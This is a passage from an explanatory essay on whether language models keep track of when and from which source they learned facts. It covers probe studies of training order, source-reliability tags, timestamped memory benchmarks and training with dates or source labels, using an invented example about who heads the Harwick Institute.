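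But recency doesn't explain everything. In another test, the researchers trained the model on the six stages and then for thirty passes on all the groups mixed together. The model had then seen every group equally recently, yet the points moved closer together but kept their original order. Probes could still tell the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy. An average over all exposures to a group might fit better, but the probes' accuracy stopped falling after the first few mixed passes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave the exact interpretation open.

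A simpler explanation is that the model is more confident about recent material and the probes detect that confidence. To test this in the two-stage model, the researchers measured seven features of the model's output, including how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. They then sorted the strings into bins by these measurements and discarded some until each bin held equal numbers from the two stages. A probe trained on the remaining strings can't use the measurements to tell the stages apart.

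Compared with discarding strings at random, this balancing reduced accuracy at only two of the last ten token positions. The researchers got a similar result when they balanced six features of the activations, such as their overall size. The training loss measures the probabilities the model gave to the preceding tokens, and balancing these had almost no effect at most positions. Accuracy fell by several percentage points when the researchers balanced measures of how uncertain and varied the model's continuations were.

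Confidence therefore accounts for some of the signal but not most of it, at least as these measures capture it. The signal may also be a graded form of familiarity, since the direction that separates strings the model has trained on from strings it hasn't also puts the six groups in the right order.

### Whether the signal could settle a conflict

No group in these experiments contradicted another, because each string belonged to only one stage and had one set of facts. The study therefore doesn't show that models use the signal to choose between conflicting claims.

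The signal may also be weaker in such cases. Okafor and Lind are rival answers about the same institute, so the signal has to reflect the age of each claim, not just how recently the model trained on texts about the institute. In the test with a seventh stage, further training made a whole group look recent. Texts about Lind might likewise make the institute look recent without marking the claim about Okafor as older.

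Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to this situation. They included every person in both stages but used different questions in each, such as a person's birth date in one and occupation in the other. Probes identified which stage a question came from only about 60 per cent of the time, and even this signal disappeared after mixed training.

A direct experiment would have to separate use of the signal from ordinary overwriting, because a model may name Lind only because the latest gradient steps made his name more probable. An experimenter could invent 2,000 institutes and teach a model one head for each, then a different head for each in a second stage. Further training on both sets of texts together could bring the two answers closer in probability, and the experimenter would keep only the institutes whose two answers were about equally probable.

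The experimenter could then use half of these institutes to train one copy of the model to name the head it had learned first, and another copy to name the head it had learned second. If both copies did well on the other half, the model must have kept some record of which conflicting claim came first, since neither copy could succeed just by giving the more probable answer.

That would show that a model can learn to use the order, but not that it does so by default. To test the default behaviour, the experimenter could take a copy without the extra training and shift its activations for one of the two claims towards the recent end of the line. If the model then chose that claim more often, and a random shift of the same size had no such effect, the signal would be influencing how it settles conflicts.

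### Learning which sources to trust

In an earlier experiment, described in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can learn during training how reliable a source is. They again replaced the names of famous people with meaningless strings. Some training texts began with one of two random tags and then defined a string, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the rest of the data, and definitions with the other never did.

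In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, some with one tag and some with the other, but without questions and answers to confirm them. The model then did better on questions about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small, first became noticeable in a model with a billion weights, and was stronger in larger ones.

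The effect disappeared when both tags were right equally often. When the tags correctly signalled whether a definition was true or false in 95 per cent of cases, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable one. A source with a good record could therefore mislead such a model, even if other training texts contradicted it.

It is hard to explain why, on a more direct test, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable tag. Perhaps it had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. But when the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

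The model also seems to have kept no usable record of the source. With the usual word order, probes of the model's activations as it answered a question could not recover which tag a definition had carried. The tag may have changed how much the model learned from a text without leaving a label that it could check later. If so, learning that a trusted source was a forger would not help the model identify which of its beliefs to drop. The forged newsletter raised the same problem for Jeffrey's rule.

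In the newspaper experiments by Li and colleagues, which involved real contradictions, a model came to favour sources that other texts had supported. These results suggest the same conclusion. But both sets of experiments used artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say their effect still needs to be reproduced with the kind of text developers use in practice.

Even when a prompt states how reliable a source is, models don't always use the information well. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gave a predictor's answer to a four-option question, along with the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than chance, so its answer should have no effect. If the predictor is never right, the model should be less likely to choose its answer. Yet models from the Gemma and Qwen families moved towards the predicted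 answer in both cases.

Models also differ in how much they respond to stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20 per cent, and 58.6 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. For a Claude model, the rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent. These figures measure how much each model responded to the stated accuracy, and don't establish how much either should have trusted the source.

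### Arrival order and timestamps

Even a perfect record of training order would be a poor substitute for dates. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) shows why by testing systems that store an AI agent's memories as text outside the model's weights. The benchmark uses real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Each system receives the successive versions of a fact and must return the current one. The table gives the percentage of 468 test questions for which each system returned the current version.

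| Rule | Normal conditions | Arrival order scrambled | Timestamps scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whichever version arrived last | 97.2 | 47.2 | 97.2 |
| Find the two best matches and choose the one with the later timestamp | 92.5 | 92.5 | 48.4 |
| Replace a version only if the new one has a later timestamp | 97.2 | 97.2 | 48.8 |
| Choose the best match, ignoring time | 46.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 |

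When the arrival order was scrambled, keeping whatever arrived last was hardly better than ignoring time. Rules that used timestamps were unaffected by the scrambling, but they failed in the same way when the timestamps were wrong.

Keeping only the version that arrived last also causes errors when fewer facts are out of order. The score for this method fell to 87.5 per cent when the outdated version arrived last for a tenth of the facts, and to 72.9 per cent when it arrived last for a quarter. The system had already deleted the current version of those facts, so its memory contained no contradiction that might have alerted anyone. Fine-tuning on the 2009 newsletters carries a similar risk.

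Dates also help a model that has both claims in its prompt. Murshed gave Qwen2.5 14B the stored versions of each fact, with the current one first. The model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly without dates and 98.3 per cent when the year appeared beside each statement. The figures for GLM-4.6 were 68.4 and 95.7 per cent.

Storing information about time helps only if something uses it. Graphiti, an existing memory system that Murshed tested, marks outdated statements as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks. On a smaller set of 150 facts, the default search returned the current version first 34.7 per cent of the time. This rose to 83.3 per cent when Murshed made the search put valid statements first. A language model could similarly encode training order in its activations but not use it when answering.

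Murshed's test favours timestamps in one respect, because the version with the latest date is always correct. The benchmark leaves out retractions and cases where it is unclear whether one statement replaces another.

### Training with dates in the text

Developers can include dates in the training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) describes an early version of this approach, in which the model trains on each text together with its date. Updating such a model with new data gave results similar to retraining from scratch but took a thirtieth as many steps, and the model kept its older knowledge.

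But a model doesn't always learn to use the dates. *Specialists Learn Faster* compares models trained on yearly records of 25,000 invented people, who sometimes changed employers. Every record began with its year. A model trained on the records in random order answered questions about all periods well, while one trained on them in date order did well on the latest period but poorly on earlier ones.

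The reason is that the year must help the model predict the text before training will teach the model to rely on it:

*benefit of the year = lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year*

Suppose ten consecutive texts about the Harwick Institute all date from 2025 and name Okafor. A model can predict her name perfectly without the year, so using the year would not reduce its loss. If instead five of the texts are from 2025 and name Okafor, and five are from 2026 and name Lind, a model that ignores the year can do no better than give each name a probability of one half, which is a loss of one bit per text. A model that uses the year can reduce this loss to zero, so training on the mixture favours learning when each person was in charge.

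Models trained in date order needed 27 to 58 per cent fewer steps to learn a new fact or replace an old one. A compromise was to shuffle the older records and present only the recent ones in date order. Models trained this way answered well about both past and present, and updating them took 16 to 44 per cent fewer steps than after shuffling everything.

Date order can also help with real web pages. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained models with 6 billion weights on successive snapshots of the web. The model trained in date order did as well on general tests as a model trained on shuffled data, and its knowledge was more up to date. The shuffled model did best on older facts, possibly because those facts appeared more often. The comparison isn't exact, since the ordered data covered 2018 to 2025 and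 the shuffled data only 2020 to 2024. A snapshot's date is also only a rough guide to the age of its pages, because old pages can stay online for years.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads that help models recall facts about a particular year. Switching these heads off made models worse at answering questions about such facts, but not about facts that don't change. The heads respond to the year in a question, such as "In 2004", so they concern event order rather than the time of training.

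A model that links Okafor with 2025 and Lind with 2026 still needs the current year to identify who heads the institute now. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as current. They asked models for the year directly, and they also had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" to find the year when the past tense gave way to the present or future. After fine-tuning, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data.

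Stating a different year in the prompt changed the year that models reported in 94.6 per cent of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7 per cent. So a model may report that the year is 2027 and still treat an earlier year as the present in other respects.

### Training with source labels

Researchers have mostly added source labels to training text to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing a website's name before each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The last 10 per cent uses plain text, because models trained only on labelled documents do worse without the labels.

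In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Quality and topic labels gave no such gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that finer quality scores did speed up training, but brought no further improvement when added to web addresses.

These gains don't show that a model believes reliable sites more. The address of a satirical newspaper would help a model predict the text that follows, even if every story were false. To test for trust, an experimenter would need to use sites that contradict one another and ask the model about the disputed facts without giving an address.

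Labels can also make some answers worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels improved performance when the prompt was long enough for the model to infer the missing label, but reduced it when the prompt was too short. A short question such as "Who heads the Harwick Institute?" contains few clues about which source would be relevant.

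A more direct approach is to train the model to name its sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes giving each pretraining document an identifier, then training the model to state which document supports its answer. The test used pretraining documents that were absent from the citation examples. If a model could reliably cite a document for both Okafor and Lind, a developer could compare the two documents' dates and origins.
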